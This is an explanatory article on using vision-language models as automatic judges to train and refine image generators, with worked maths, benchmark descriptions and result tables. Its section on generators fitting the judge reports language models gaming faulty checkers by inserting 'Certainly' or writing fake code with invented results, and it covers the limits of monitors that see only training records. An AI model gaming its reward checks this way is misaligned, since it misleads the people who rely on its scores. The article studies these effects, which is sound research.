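# Vision-language models as judges of image generators: how far improvement without human labels can go

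## How a generator and a judge form a loop

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Current generators make attractive pictures much more reliably than they make pictures that match the prompt. For example, a prompt for two cats may produce three. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can often detect such mistakes. The two models can therefore form a loop without human labels. The generator makes an image, the VLM judges it against the prompt, and the verdict is used either to correct that image or to retrain the generator. The same arrangement works for video and for graphics that a model writes as code. How much a generator can improve this way, and what stops the improvement, are open questions.

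### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to captioned images step by step until only noise remains, and teach a neural network to reverse the steps. To make a new picture, a sampler starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove it gradually. In the notation of *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), the starting noise is x_T, the images that follow are x_(T−1), x_(T−2) and so on, and the finished picture is x_0. At each step the network takes the current noisy image, the prompt and the step number, and outputs the centre of a bell-shaped probability distribution. The sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image from that distribution.

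A flow model replaces the random draw with a velocity, which its network outputs to specify how fast and in which direction each value in the image should change. In each Euler step, the sampler moves the whole image a short distance along that velocity. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) uses 40 Euler steps per image with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a generator with downloadable weights. The only randomness is in the starting noise, which is set by a number called the seed. The same prompt and seed therefore give the same image, so trying a new seed may produce a correct image where the last one was wrong.

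The prompt steers every step, but nothing in the procedure goes back to count the cats.

### From a picture to a verdict

A VLM writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. VQAScore, a common scoring method, uses these probabilities directly. It gives the VLM the image and a single question containing the whole prompt, then takes the probability that the answer is "Yes" as the score. Bhatnagar's version of the question is "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no." A loop that has to rank sixteen images needs the probability because a "Yes" at 0.55 and a "Yes" at 0.99 are identical as text.

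But a single question about a long prompt is a coarse test, so many judges split the prompt into parts. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into atoms, each an object, an attribute (counts included) or a relation. The prompt "two cats left of a red chair" has five atoms: *cats*, *two*, *chair*, *red* and *left of*. The VLM gets one question per atom, and the judge records the probability of each correct answer.

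Suppose the generator has produced three cats to the left of a red chair, and the five probabilities come out as 0.99 for the cats, 0.10 for their number, 0.99 for the chair, 0.98 for its colour and 0.95 for the position. The arithmetic mean is 0.80, which looks respectable for a picture that is wrong. The geometric mean multiplies the five numbers and takes the fifth root:

(0.99 × 0.10 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95)^(1/5) ≈ 0.62

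One low factor makes the whole product low, so the geometric mean tracks whether the image matches the entire prompt, while the arithmetic mean tracks how many parts of the prompt it matches. Kamath and colleagues call this family of scores Soft-TIFA. A judge can also skip the questions and use prompt likelihood, the probability the VLM assigns to the original prompt as a description of the image.

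### One prompt through a test-time loop

A test-time loop improves a single output while the generator's weights stay fixed. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) presents one built from four parts: a generator, a verifier that scores images, a critic that proposes corrections in words, and an editing model that changes an existing image according to an instruction. VLMs serve as the verifier and critic.

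Suppose the generator produces three cats and a red chair, and the verifier scores the image. The critic receives the image and the prompt and returns an action with a short instruction, here CONTINUE and "remove one cat". The editor removes a cat but also turns the chair brown. The critic can then return BACKTRACK, which discards the last edit, goes back to the earlier image and tries a better instruction, such as "remove the cat on the far left and keep the chair red". If the first image had been hopeless, RESTART would have sent the prompt and a new instruction back to the generator. Once the image matches the prompt, the critic returns STOP.

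Jaiswal and colleagues measure compute in calls to the generator or editor, counted as the number of rounds times the number of parallel streams. For their hardest prompts, they gave Qwen-Image, an open generator, 16 calls, which is enough for eight rounds in two streams, for example. The same 16 calls could instead produce 16 independent images, from which a judge picks the best. This simpler procedure, called best-of-N, is the baseline that a more complex loop has to beat with the same number of calls.

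The model that judges images inside the loop should not also evaluate the final result. An image selected for its high score from a judge will look good by that judge's score even where the judge was wrong. Jaiswal and colleagues therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash as verifier and critic, and stronger models for the final evaluation, either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o depending on the test. Below, *judge* means the model inside the loop, and *evaluator* means the model or person that measures the outcome afterwards.

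### Training on the judge's scores

A test-time loop has to run again in full for each new prompt. A training loop changes the generator's weights, so later images are better even without a judge. This is usually done with reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces images, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The score is called the reward.

Black and colleagues made this work for diffusion by treating each denoising step as a decision. Every step is a random draw from a distribution the network itself has specified, so its probability is known exactly. The reward r arrives only at the end, for the finished image, and the update follows the average over many images of

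r(x_0, c) × Σ_t ∇ log p(x_(t−1) | x_t, c)

where c is the prompt and ∇ marks the direction in weight space that makes a step more likely. Every step that led to a well-scored image gets a push upwards in proportion to the score. The judge can remain a black box, since only its number enters. A flow model poses a small difficulty here, because an Euler step involves no draw and hence has no probability to raise. Flow-GRPO, the training method Bhatnagar studies, gets around this by adding randomness to the flow sampler.

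Raw scores make a poor reward, because prompts differ in difficulty. A score of 0.62 may be excellent for a crowded street scene and feeble for two cats. Group-relative methods solve this by generating several images for the same prompt and comparing them only with each other. The advantage of image *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The flawed picture above scored 0.62. It and three more attempts at the same prompt have a mean score of 0.68 and a standard deviation of about 0.22.

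| Image | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (three cats) | 0.62 | −0.06 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.90 | +0.22 | +1.01 |
| C | 0.35 | −0.33 | −1.51 |
| D | 0.85 | +0.17 | +0.78 |

Training makes the steps behind B and D more probable and those behind A and C less probable. Anything that adds the same amount to every score in the group cancels out, so a judge that scores all the images for one prompt too high by the same amount does no harm. *Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own reward. If all the scores are equal, as when all four images fail and the judge cannot rank them, the numerators are all zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

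Real runs use larger groups. Huang and colleagues generated 16 images for each of 32 prompts at every training step and ran 380 steps, so a VLM scored about 195,000 images.

A score is the least informative form of feedback. It ranks images but does not show what made one better, so the generator has to be improved by trial and error. A gradient provides much more information. If the developer can differentiate through the judge and the sampler, the gradient gives the direction in which to change every pixel, and through the pixels every weight, to raise the score. This requires access to the judge's internals, and the direction is only as good as the judge's response to tiny changes in an image. The third form is written feedback, such as "Remove one cat", which can identify both the fault and the remedy. It works with models available only through a company's interface, but it depends on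 an editor or generator that can carry out the instruction.

All of these ideas predate the current loops. *CogView* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2021) generated 60 images per caption and kept the one from which the model, fine-tuned to write captions, could best predict the original text, measured by the average of −log p over the caption's tokens. This was best-of-N selection with the model judging its own images. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-3 to turn a prompt into questions and a visual question-answering model to answer them from the image. The share of correct answers correlated with human ratings at 0.60, against 0.33 for the then-standard CLIPScore, which compares numerical summaries of image and text. Two months later, Black and colleagues closed the loop by training the generator on a VLM's feedback. LLaVA answered the question "what is happening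 in this image?", and the reward was the similarity between its answer and the prompt.

### What "without human annotation" leaves in

Black and colleagues describe this last result as needing no "additional data collection or human annotation". The word "additional" matters because such loops leave out only human judgement of the images they produce, meaning preference labels, where a person picks the better of two pictures, and ratings on a scale. Another reward in the same paper scores beauty with a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings, so those ratings still influence the generator even though nobody rates a picture during training. Huang and colleagues avoid this indirect use of human ratings too, by using a pretrained VLM with no preference labels and no further tuning.

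Although the loop runs without human labels, the models in it were trained with them. Generators learn from images paired with captions (about 30 million pairs for CogView), and people wrote many of the captions used to train both generators and VLMs. VLMs have usually also been trained on answers that people wrote or rated. Some video loops compare the output with real footage, and people still have to check whether the evaluator can be trusted.

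### The benchmarks

A benchmark here is a fixed set of prompts, or a recipe for making them, with a rule for scoring the results. The oldest still in wide use is GenEval (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023). Its 553 prompts use simple templates to ask for one object, two objects, a specific number of objects, a colour, a position, or two objects in different colours. An object detector finds the objects, ordinary code counts them and compares their coordinates, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identifies colours. An image scores 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise. At release, these scores agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. For recent generators, GenEval's scores have drifted from human ones by as much as 17.7 points.

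GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues' successor to GenEval, has 800 prompts, 100 at each length from 3 to 10 atoms. The VLM Qwen3-VL-8B answers the questions, and the main score reported is usually the Soft-TIFA geometric mean described above. This score ranks images well, but it is easy to misread as the percentage of images that are correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6, yet people who checked its images found only 31.0% of them fully correct. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) adds a second evaluator from another model family, InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same questions. This is a sensible precaution when a loop's judge belongs to the same family as the official evaluator, as is the case for the Qwen3-VL model that Huang and colleagues use by default.

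*ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts of adjustable difficulty. The setting k is the number of concepts, such as a texture, a size or a spatial relation, added to one starting object. At k=7, GPT-4o answers eight yes/no questions about each image, and the image passes only if it satisfies all eight. A generator that got each concept right 95% of the time, independently, would pass 66% of such prompts. GPT-4o also judges some concepts more reliably than others, matching the majority of human annotators on 91% of object questions and 73% of spatial ones.

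*TIIF-Bench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 5,000 prompts sorted into basic, advanced and designer levels, each in a short and a long version with the same meaning. A VLM answers a checklist of yes/no questions about each image without seeing the full prompt, because VLMs that see the prompt tend to report things the image lacks or score too generously. In one example, a VLM gave 85 out of 100 to an image meant to show eight bottles, even though it wrote in its explanation that there were ten.

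*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the standard reference for video, covers human fidelity, controllability, creativity, physics and commonsense in 18 narrower dimensions. It reasonably combines several scoring methods. For plots and interactions, a VLM describes the video and a language model compares the description with the prompt. The benchmark checks simple visible facts with several overlapping questions, such as whether a river starts out blue, ends up brown and changes colour in between. Specialised detectors check for deformed hands, faces and bodies.

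### Three meanings of "semantic ceiling"

The semantic ceiling of a loop is the best prompt-following its generator can reach within that loop. Researchers locate this limit in different places but use the same phrase for all of them, which causes much of their apparent disagreement.

On one reading the ceiling is what the generator produces at least once in many tries. The measure is pass@N, the chance that N images for a prompt include a correct one. If a test run made n images and c of them were correct, the estimate is

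pass@N = 1 − C(n−c, N) / C(n, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct images among 32, a single draw succeeds 6% of the time and a set of eight contains a success 44% of the time. Bhatnagar calls pass@N the upper bound for any picker, which it is, since nobody can pick an image that was never made. It always depends on N, so a claim about this ceiling means little until it says how many tries the generator had. It also does not bind a loop with an editor, which can repair an image as well as choose one.

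The phrase can also refer to what the generator itself can recognise. This applies to unified models such as BAGEL, which have an understanding branch that turns images into text and a generation branch that turns text into images. Huang and colleagues used BAGEL's understanding branch to score the output of its generation branch, with no outside model. If the understanding branch cannot distinguish cats on the left of a chair from cats on the right, nothing in the loop can teach the generation branch the difference.

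Finally, whichever model is the judge, improvement is limited by the differences it can detect between images. Huang and colleagues write that the reward model "determines the ceiling that the trained policy can ultimately approach", the policy being the generator in training. Under the group-relative formula, when the judge gives two images the same score, training favors neither. When a model judges itself, this limit is the limit of its own understanding, but an outside judge can detect differences that the model can't. For example, a unified model might place the two cats correctly once in fifty tries, while its understanding branch gives left and right placements the same score. If it judged itself, it would have no signal to make the correct placement more common. A larger VLM that can tell left from right would provide that signal, as long as the group is large enough to include a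 correct image.

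## Three views of how far the loop can go

Researchers disagree about where the improvement stops. The recognition view is that the generator can learn to draw whatever the judge can recognise, because recognising a correct picture is easier than drawing one. The sampling view is that the loop makes the generator's rare successes common and adds little else. The judge-error view is that the generator ends up fitting the judge's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

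Most of the theory behind these views comes from work on language models, whose answers to maths and programming problems are easy to check. The formulas involve only outputs, scores and probabilities, so they also apply to images, though the measured numbers may differ.

### Recognising is easier than drawing

Researchers who build unified models state the recognition view most openly. *SRUM* (Jin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) treats the generation branch as a student and the understanding branch as its teacher, because a model can often recognize that an image doesn't match a prompt even when it can't generate one that does. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that the prompt already contains a full description of the desired picture, so a model that understands images well can check its own images against the prompt.

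*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three cases in which recognition is easier than production. A puzzle can be hard to solve but easy to check. A person can recognise a masterpiece without being able to paint one. A fact can be easier to recognise than to recall, as when someone picks out a forgotten name from a list. A language model also has to choose between only two tokens to give a yes/no verdict, but has to get a whole sequence right to write an answer. The difference should be even larger for pictures, because the generator must get every region right, while the judge only has to notice one that is wrong.

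Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight open language models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and they retained recognition better than production when training moved on to unrelated facts. But after training replaced an old answer with a new one, the models still accepted both as correct, even though they produced only the new one. An image judge with the same flaw would accept some wrong pictures along with the right ones.

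Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, supply a formal model. Write p(x | c) for the probability that the generator produces image x from prompt c, and s(x, c) for the judge's score. The scores define a reweighted generator,

p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) · w(s(x, c))

where w turns a score into a weight, and ∝ means "proportional to", with everything rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The simplest choice of w is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest, which amounts to throwing away every image the judge rejects. The generation-verification gap is the average quality of the reweighted generator's images minus the average quality of the original's.

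Suppose 10% of a generator's images are correct, and the judge passes all of these and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 images, 10 correct and 18 wrong ones pass, so 10/28, or 36%, of the passing images are correct, which is 26 percentage points higher than before filtering. Retraining on the passing images should raise the generator's success rate by about that much, minus whatever the generator fails to copy. If the judge passed correct and wrong images equally often, filtering would not change the percentage that are correct.

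Song and colleagues measured the gap for language models on maths problems, drawing 128 answers to each. The gap was larger when a more capable judge assessed the same generator, and smaller when the same judge assessed a more capable generator, because its mistakes are harder to spot. This is good evidence that the judge's ability affects how much improvement is available.

But models could not always check answers that are easy to check in principle. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 answered 8.8% correctly, and filtering its own answers added 17 points. The 7-billion version gained nothing. On trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Some image prompts pose the same problem, since a VLM that has never seen a particular village church can't tell whether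 a picture shows it. Others depend on skills, such as counting cats, that a judge may have and a generator may lack.

Repeating the loop also brought smaller gains than the term "self-improvement" suggests. When Song and colleagues had models answer school maths problems, filter their own answers and retrain, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 and 72 billion parameters. Someone who holds the recognition view could reply that the loop should stop there, because the model has caught up with its own judgement and needs a better judge. But the 7-billion-parameter model also became less likely to find at least one correct answer in many tries, which looks less like catching up. Another possible explanation is that the formula multiplies the generator's own probabilities, so it can only redistribute what the generator already produces.

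### Rare successes become common

Training loops often include a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new generator q, it is the average of log [q(x | c) / p(x | c)] over the images that q produces. With r(x, c) as the reward and β as the price of moving away, training tries to find the q that maximises

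Σ_x q(x | c) r(x, c) − β Σ_x q(x | c) log [q(x | c) / p(x | c)]

The best q has a simple form. Since r = β log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm, which turns the whole expression into

−β Σ_x q(x | c) log [q(x | c) / (p(x | c) exp(r(x, c)/β))]

Now let Z(c) be the sum of p(x | c) exp(r(x, c)/β) over all images, and define

p*(x | c) = p(x | c) exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

The objective then equals β log Z(c) minus β times the KL divergence between q and p*. The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p*, so p* is the optimum. This optimum is also Song and colleagues' reweighted generator, with exp(s/β) as the weight.

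The sampling view follows from the factor p(x | c). If the original generator gives an image zero probability, the product is zero however large the exponential is. When the probability is above zero, training can raise it a lot. If correct images get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct image by e^(1/β). A generator that succeeds 5% of the time would reach 28% with β = 0.5 and 89% with β = 0.2.

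Best-of-N can achieve something similar without training. If the generator succeeds 5% of the time, 16 tries include a correct image with probability 1 − 0.95^16 = 56%, and a perfect picker will find it. With 64 tries, the probability rises to 96%. Training does this search in advance, so a user gets from one image what used to take dozens. But if the generator succeeds only once in 10,000 tries, 16 tries include a correct image just 0.16% of the time. A training loop with groups of 16 would then have a correct image to reward about once in every 625 visits to the prompt.

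Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, develop this view for models that judge themselves. They ask how a model can get better by studying its own answers, given that processing data cannot create information that wasn't already there. They propose that the model has "hidden knowledge". It can assign a high score to a good answer once it has one, but searching through all possible answers for the best is computationally hard. Training on the highest-scoring answers "sharpens" the model, moving probability towards answers it already rates highly. The benefit is computational, because later answers no longer need the search.

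In experiments on six tasks with seven models, Huang, Block and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. This often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. They then fine-tuned some of the models on answers chosen this way, and much of the benefit remained when those models answered only once.

They also prove a limit on any method that only samples from the original model and looks up the probabilities of its answers. In the worst case, the number of samples such a method needs grows in proportion to their coverage coefficient, which is the average over prompts of 1/p(y* | c), where y* is the answer the model rates highest. This is roughly the number of draws it takes to see that answer once, so it is 20 if the answer has a probability of 5% and 10,000 if the probability is one in 10,000. The limit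 doesn't apply to reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unfamiliar answers, which can sometimes succeed without good coverage.

Experiments on reasoning problems mostly fit the sampling view. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), training raised single-try success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the chance of succeeding within 256 tries fell steadily. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared which questions models could solve before and after training, mostly with a thousand or more tries at each. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised single-try success from 12% to 96%, yet with 2,048 tries both versions solved every puzzle. Across all the benchmarks, one model solved 48 new questions after training but failed on 175 that it had solved before.

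A plausible explanation for the losses comes from *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), which models group-relative reinforcement learning as a competition between kinds of answer. In this model, if several kinds are correct, the one that starts out most common eventually replaces the others. A generator that usually draws two cats side by side might therefore stop drawing them at opposite ends of a sofa, although both pictures match the prompt.

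The 48 gains still count against the strict view that training adds nothing. On three types of puzzle, a trained model kept its lead at the largest number of tries that Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested, so the evidence better fits the weaker view that training adds little.

The zero in the derivation also matters less than it may seem, because language models normally give every token some probability and the bell-shaped distributions in a diffusion sampler extend to every possible image. In practice, a success must be common enough to turn up within the budget. The derivation treats each prompt separately, but a real generator uses the same weights for all of them, so training on "two cats" could help with "seven cats" even if the generator has never managed seven. Song and colleagues considered such transfer possible in their language models, but the only extra gains they observed came from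 better formatting.

Outside help can let a loop improve on prompts where the model never succeeds by itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a little guidance from a teacher on problems near the edge of the model's ability produced some successes, which reinforcement learning could then build on. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found something similar with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example solutions. With the same base model and dataset, fine-tuning did not reduce the net number of questions within reach on any of six maths benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. The limit therefore seems to be specific to loops that only score a model's own attempts. For an image generator, an editor that moves the second cat into place could supply the missing success.

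### The generator ends up fitting the judge

The formula for p* includes the judge's score but no term for correctness. As β shrinks, all the probability moves to the images with the highest score, including any wrong ones the judge rates as highly as right ones. The damage depends on whether the judge keeps making the same mistakes.

Suppose the loop uses the same judge as before, which passes every correct image and 20% of the wrong ones. In each round, the loop filters the images and retrains the generator to reproduce those that pass. The first round raises the share of correct images from 10% to 36%. If the judge's errors are random, it also passes 20% of the remaining wrong images in each later round, so every round multiplies the odds of a correct image by 1/0.2 = 5. The odds go from 1:9 to 5:9, 25:9 and 125:9, which means 74% of the images are correct after the second round and 93%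 after the third.

If the same wrong images pass every time, the filter removes nothing more after the first round, and the correct share stays at 36%. This could happen if, for example, the judge always fails to detect a third cat half hidden behind the chair.

Real judges probably make both random and persistent errors, and a few persistent ones can set the limit on improvement. Suppose 90 of 100 initial images are wrong. Two of the wrong images always pass, and the other 88 pass at random just often enough to keep the overall error rate at 20%. The random errors gradually disappear, leaving 10 correct images for every 2 persistent errors, or 83% correct.

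| Wrong images that pass | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh 20% each round | 36% | 74% | 93% | 100% |
| 2 of the 90 always, the rest at random | 36% | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| The same 20% each round | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |

Someone who tested the judge once, on the first batch of images, would measure the same error rate in all three cases.

For random errors, Rad and colleagues derive a similar result for group-relative reinforcement learning. Let J be the share of correct answers that the judge passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes, which is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in the example. In their model, if J is above zero, training eventually eliminates the wrong answers, provided the model sometimes gets the answer right to begin with. More noise only slows this down. At J = 0 training favors neither correct nor wrong answers, and below zero wrong answers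 eventually replace correct ones. When they corrupted the rewards for a model learning to write Python programs, performance switched from improving to declining as J fell below zero, as predicted. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that training on programming tasks tolerated considerable noise. The average test reward peaked at 0.892 with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, and still reached 0.869 with 30% of each.

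Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyze a simple case of repeated filtering by a judge with a consistent bias. Their generator is a linear regression that estimates the true coefficients θ*. The judge has its own estimate, θ_c, and accepts a data point if it lies close enough to what θ_c predicts. In each round the generator makes new data, the judge filters it, and the next generator is fitted to what remains. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the estimates converge to θ_c, which the paper calls the judge's "knowledge center". A stricter judge speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit.

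A loop can therefore look successful for a while and then go wrong. The first estimate comes from limited real data, so it contains a lot of random error, which filtering reduces. If the judge is unbiased, the improvement continues until the estimate is correct. If the judge is mildly biased, the early gains level off or reverse as the estimate approaches the judge's incorrect one. If the judge is strongly biased, the generator ends up worse than it started.

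Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern with images of handwritten digits. They trained a small generator on 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on the 10% of its images that a separate judge rated most realistic. They measured the result with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The best run reached 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker judges, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. The strongest judge had been trained on 60,000 real images, so its ratings could carry information that the generator lacked. That also supports the recognition view. The theory deals with regression, where there is one correct answer, and is harder to extend to open-ended prompts such as "two cats left of a red chair", which many different pictures would satisfy.

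Retraining can also raise a prompt-following score without a judge. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own unfiltered images for ten generations. The images lost variety and background detail, but they matched their captions better by CLIP score. Objects that the captions didn't mention had disappeared. Researchers therefore need to compare a loop with unfiltered retraining before they attribute a higher score to its judge.

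In the filtering example, a persistent error never becomes more common relative to the correct images. With reinforcement learning it can, because the model may learn to produce the error more often. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on arithmetic by adding one fault at a time to a perfect checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format, and its improvement was only delayed. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model adopted the word and its accuracy levelled off too low. When the accepted word was "python", the model started writing fake code with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the perfect checker.

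The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Even a fault that rarely mattered at first could ruin training if the model learned to trigger it. After reviewing 58 studies of language models, Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate.

Faults that arise naturally may be milder than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that accept some incorrect programs. The share of wrongly accepted programs stayed flat in two of the three families and drifted down in the third. The flat cases resemble the bottom row of the table, where errors persist without spreading.

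### Where the views part

The views disagree most clearly about images that repeated sampling would almost never produce. Suppose an untrained generator makes more and more images for a prompt, and people look for a correct one. If the sampling view is right, the untrained generator should eventually match the trained one. If the recognition view is right, the trained generator should keep its lead wherever the judge can detect the difference. In Bhatnagar's comparison, the untrained generator caught up on some prompts but stayed far behind on those that specify a position.

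The form of the feedback could change that answer. The formula for p* assumes that the judge only scores finished images. A gradient or a written criticism can point towards an image that the generator has never made, so it may improve the generator further than a score can. Such feedback gives the generator more of the judge's knowledge, which makes it attractive on the recognition view, but it also passes on more of the judge's mistakes, which is the concern on the judge-error view. Gradients are especially risky because they can exploit tiny pixel changes that affect the judge but that no person would notice.

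Song and colleagues' results favor using the most capable judge available. But *Read It Back*, by Huang and colleagues, found that larger judges did not always train a better image generator, and that a unified model's own understanding branch could match them. This is unsurprising on the sampling view, because extra knowledge adds little once a judge ranks the generator's own images well. However, a model that judges its own images may make the same errors in judging as in generating, which is the main concern on the judge-error view.

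The views also lead to different tests of a judge. Its accuracy on a fixed set of images shows how much it can improve the first round. To predict what happens after many rounds, a developer would need to know whether the same errors recur and whether the generator can learn to cause them. These tests matter less under the sampling view, in which the generator sets the limit.

Finally, the views differ on whether a loop can run safely without outside evidence. A self-judging model seems to need none if it is reliably better at understanding images than at drawing them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show what can go wrong if it isn't. They consider a judge that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. If a is the share of all outputs that the judge accepts, and h is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, then the average reward is a, but the share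 of correct outputs is a(1 − h). In the filtering example, a starts at 0.28 and h at 0.64, so about 10% of the images are correct. If training raised a to 0.40 and h to 0.80, the average reward would rise while the share of correct images fell to 8%.

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone cannot show which accepted images are correct. Swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" among those images would leave every image, score and gradient in the record unchanged. No monitor that relies on the record alone can therefore detect the errors, and no correction based on it can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct images. That guarantee requires audits, which independently check whether accepted images are correct. Adding more VLM judges is a weak substitute if they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges were equivalent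 to only about two independent votes.

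## Does training reach images that repeated sampling would miss?

Repeated sampling can improve results a lot without any training. In *SANA 1.5*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew 2,048 images from their generator for each GenEval prompt and had a small VLM pick one. This raised the GenEval score from 0.81 to 0.96, and the score on prompts that specify a position from 0.59 to 0.96. An older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, gained even more. It put the objects in the right places for 4% of the position prompts with single images and 75% with picked images.

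The picker had an unusual advantage, though, because it had in effect been trained to imitate the metric that would later score its picks. Commercial VLMs had rated images inconsistently from run to run and had favored whichever image came first, so Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter VLM on about two million images that GenEval's own software had labelled right or wrong. The score of 0.96 is therefore close to the best that any picker could have achieved on GenEval, and a user with an ordinary VLM should expect a lower one.

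Reinforcement learning takes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to about the same GenEval score, 0.95, with one image per prompt. Bhatnagar defines the exchange rate as the smallest N at which best-of-N sampling from the untrained generator is correct as often as a single image from the trained one.

### One trained image against sixteen untrained ones

The trained generator in Bhatnagar's study is the public Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its training reward came from the GenEval object detector, not a VLM. Bhatnagar used VLMs only to compare the two generators, one as the picker and another as an evaluator. The results therefore show what training on an automatic score can do, but not whether training on a VLM's score would do the same.

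The comparison uses 398 new prompts in GenEval's wording. Of these, 258 use objects that the reward detector can recognize and combine them in harder ways than the training prompts did, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". The other 140 use everyday objects that the detector can't recognize, such as crowns and sunflowers.

InternVL3.5-8B picks among the untrained generator's images by answering one yes/no question about each. Two other models, which the paper calls judges, then evaluate the result. Qwen3-VL-8B answers separate questions about objects, counts, colours and positions, while the detector OWLv2 finds the objects and GenEval's rules and colour classifier check them. An image counts as correct only if both judges accept it. Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar fixed the picker, the budget of 16 images and a single primary test in a time-stamped plan, which makes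 it much harder to choose a flattering comparison afterwards.

A single image from the untrained generator was correct for 41.2% of the prompts, compared with 68.0% for a single image from the trained generator. With a perfect picker, which always finds a correct image if there is one, the untrained generator needed 7.5 images per prompt to match the trained generator's single image (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). The number was similar for another generator, FLUX.1-dev, at 6.4.

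In the primary test, best-of-16 with a real picker, the VLM, was correct for 58.8% of the prompts, 9.3 percentage points below a single image from the trained generator. Doubling the budget to 32 images raised this only to 60.3%. Most of the shortfall came from the picker, because the 16 images included a correct one for 75.6% of the prompts. With pickers of 14 and 38 billion parameters, the shortfall was still 6.2 and 8.4 points. The reward used in training was no better as a picker. On the prompts whose objects it covers, it picked a correct image 43.2% of the time, compared with 46.0% for the VLM. Best-of-16 from the trained generator, which combines training and picking, was correct for 77.8% of the prompts.

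The two evaluators gave conflicting results on the primary test. Best-of-16 was 9.6 points behind one trained image by the detector alone, but 2.0 points ahead by the VLM alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Bhatnagar therefore asked people to label the images without knowing which generator had made them. By their labels, best-of-16 was 5.5 points behind. A repeat with a fresh draw of images, planned before the draw, put it 6.5 points behind.

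In a further check, people labelled the images that a perfect picker would choose if it relied on the two automatic evaluators. They also looked through up to eight images per prompt from the untrained generator themselves, stopping at the first correct one. For all these checks, the table shows the share of prompts where people judged the picked image correct minus the share where they judged the trained generator's image correct, in percentage points.

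| Picker and number of untrained images | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B VLM, 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| 8B VLM, 16 (repeat) | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38B VLM, 16 (same images as the repeat) | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Automatic evaluators, 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Automatic evaluators, 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

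### Positions are the exception

The averages combine very different results for prompts that specify a position and prompts that don't. On prompts without a position, a person found a correct image among the untrained model's first three 76.2% of the time, and a single image from the trained model was correct 75.9% of the time. On prompts with a position, a person found a correct image among eight from the untrained model for only 51.9% of the prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92.4%.

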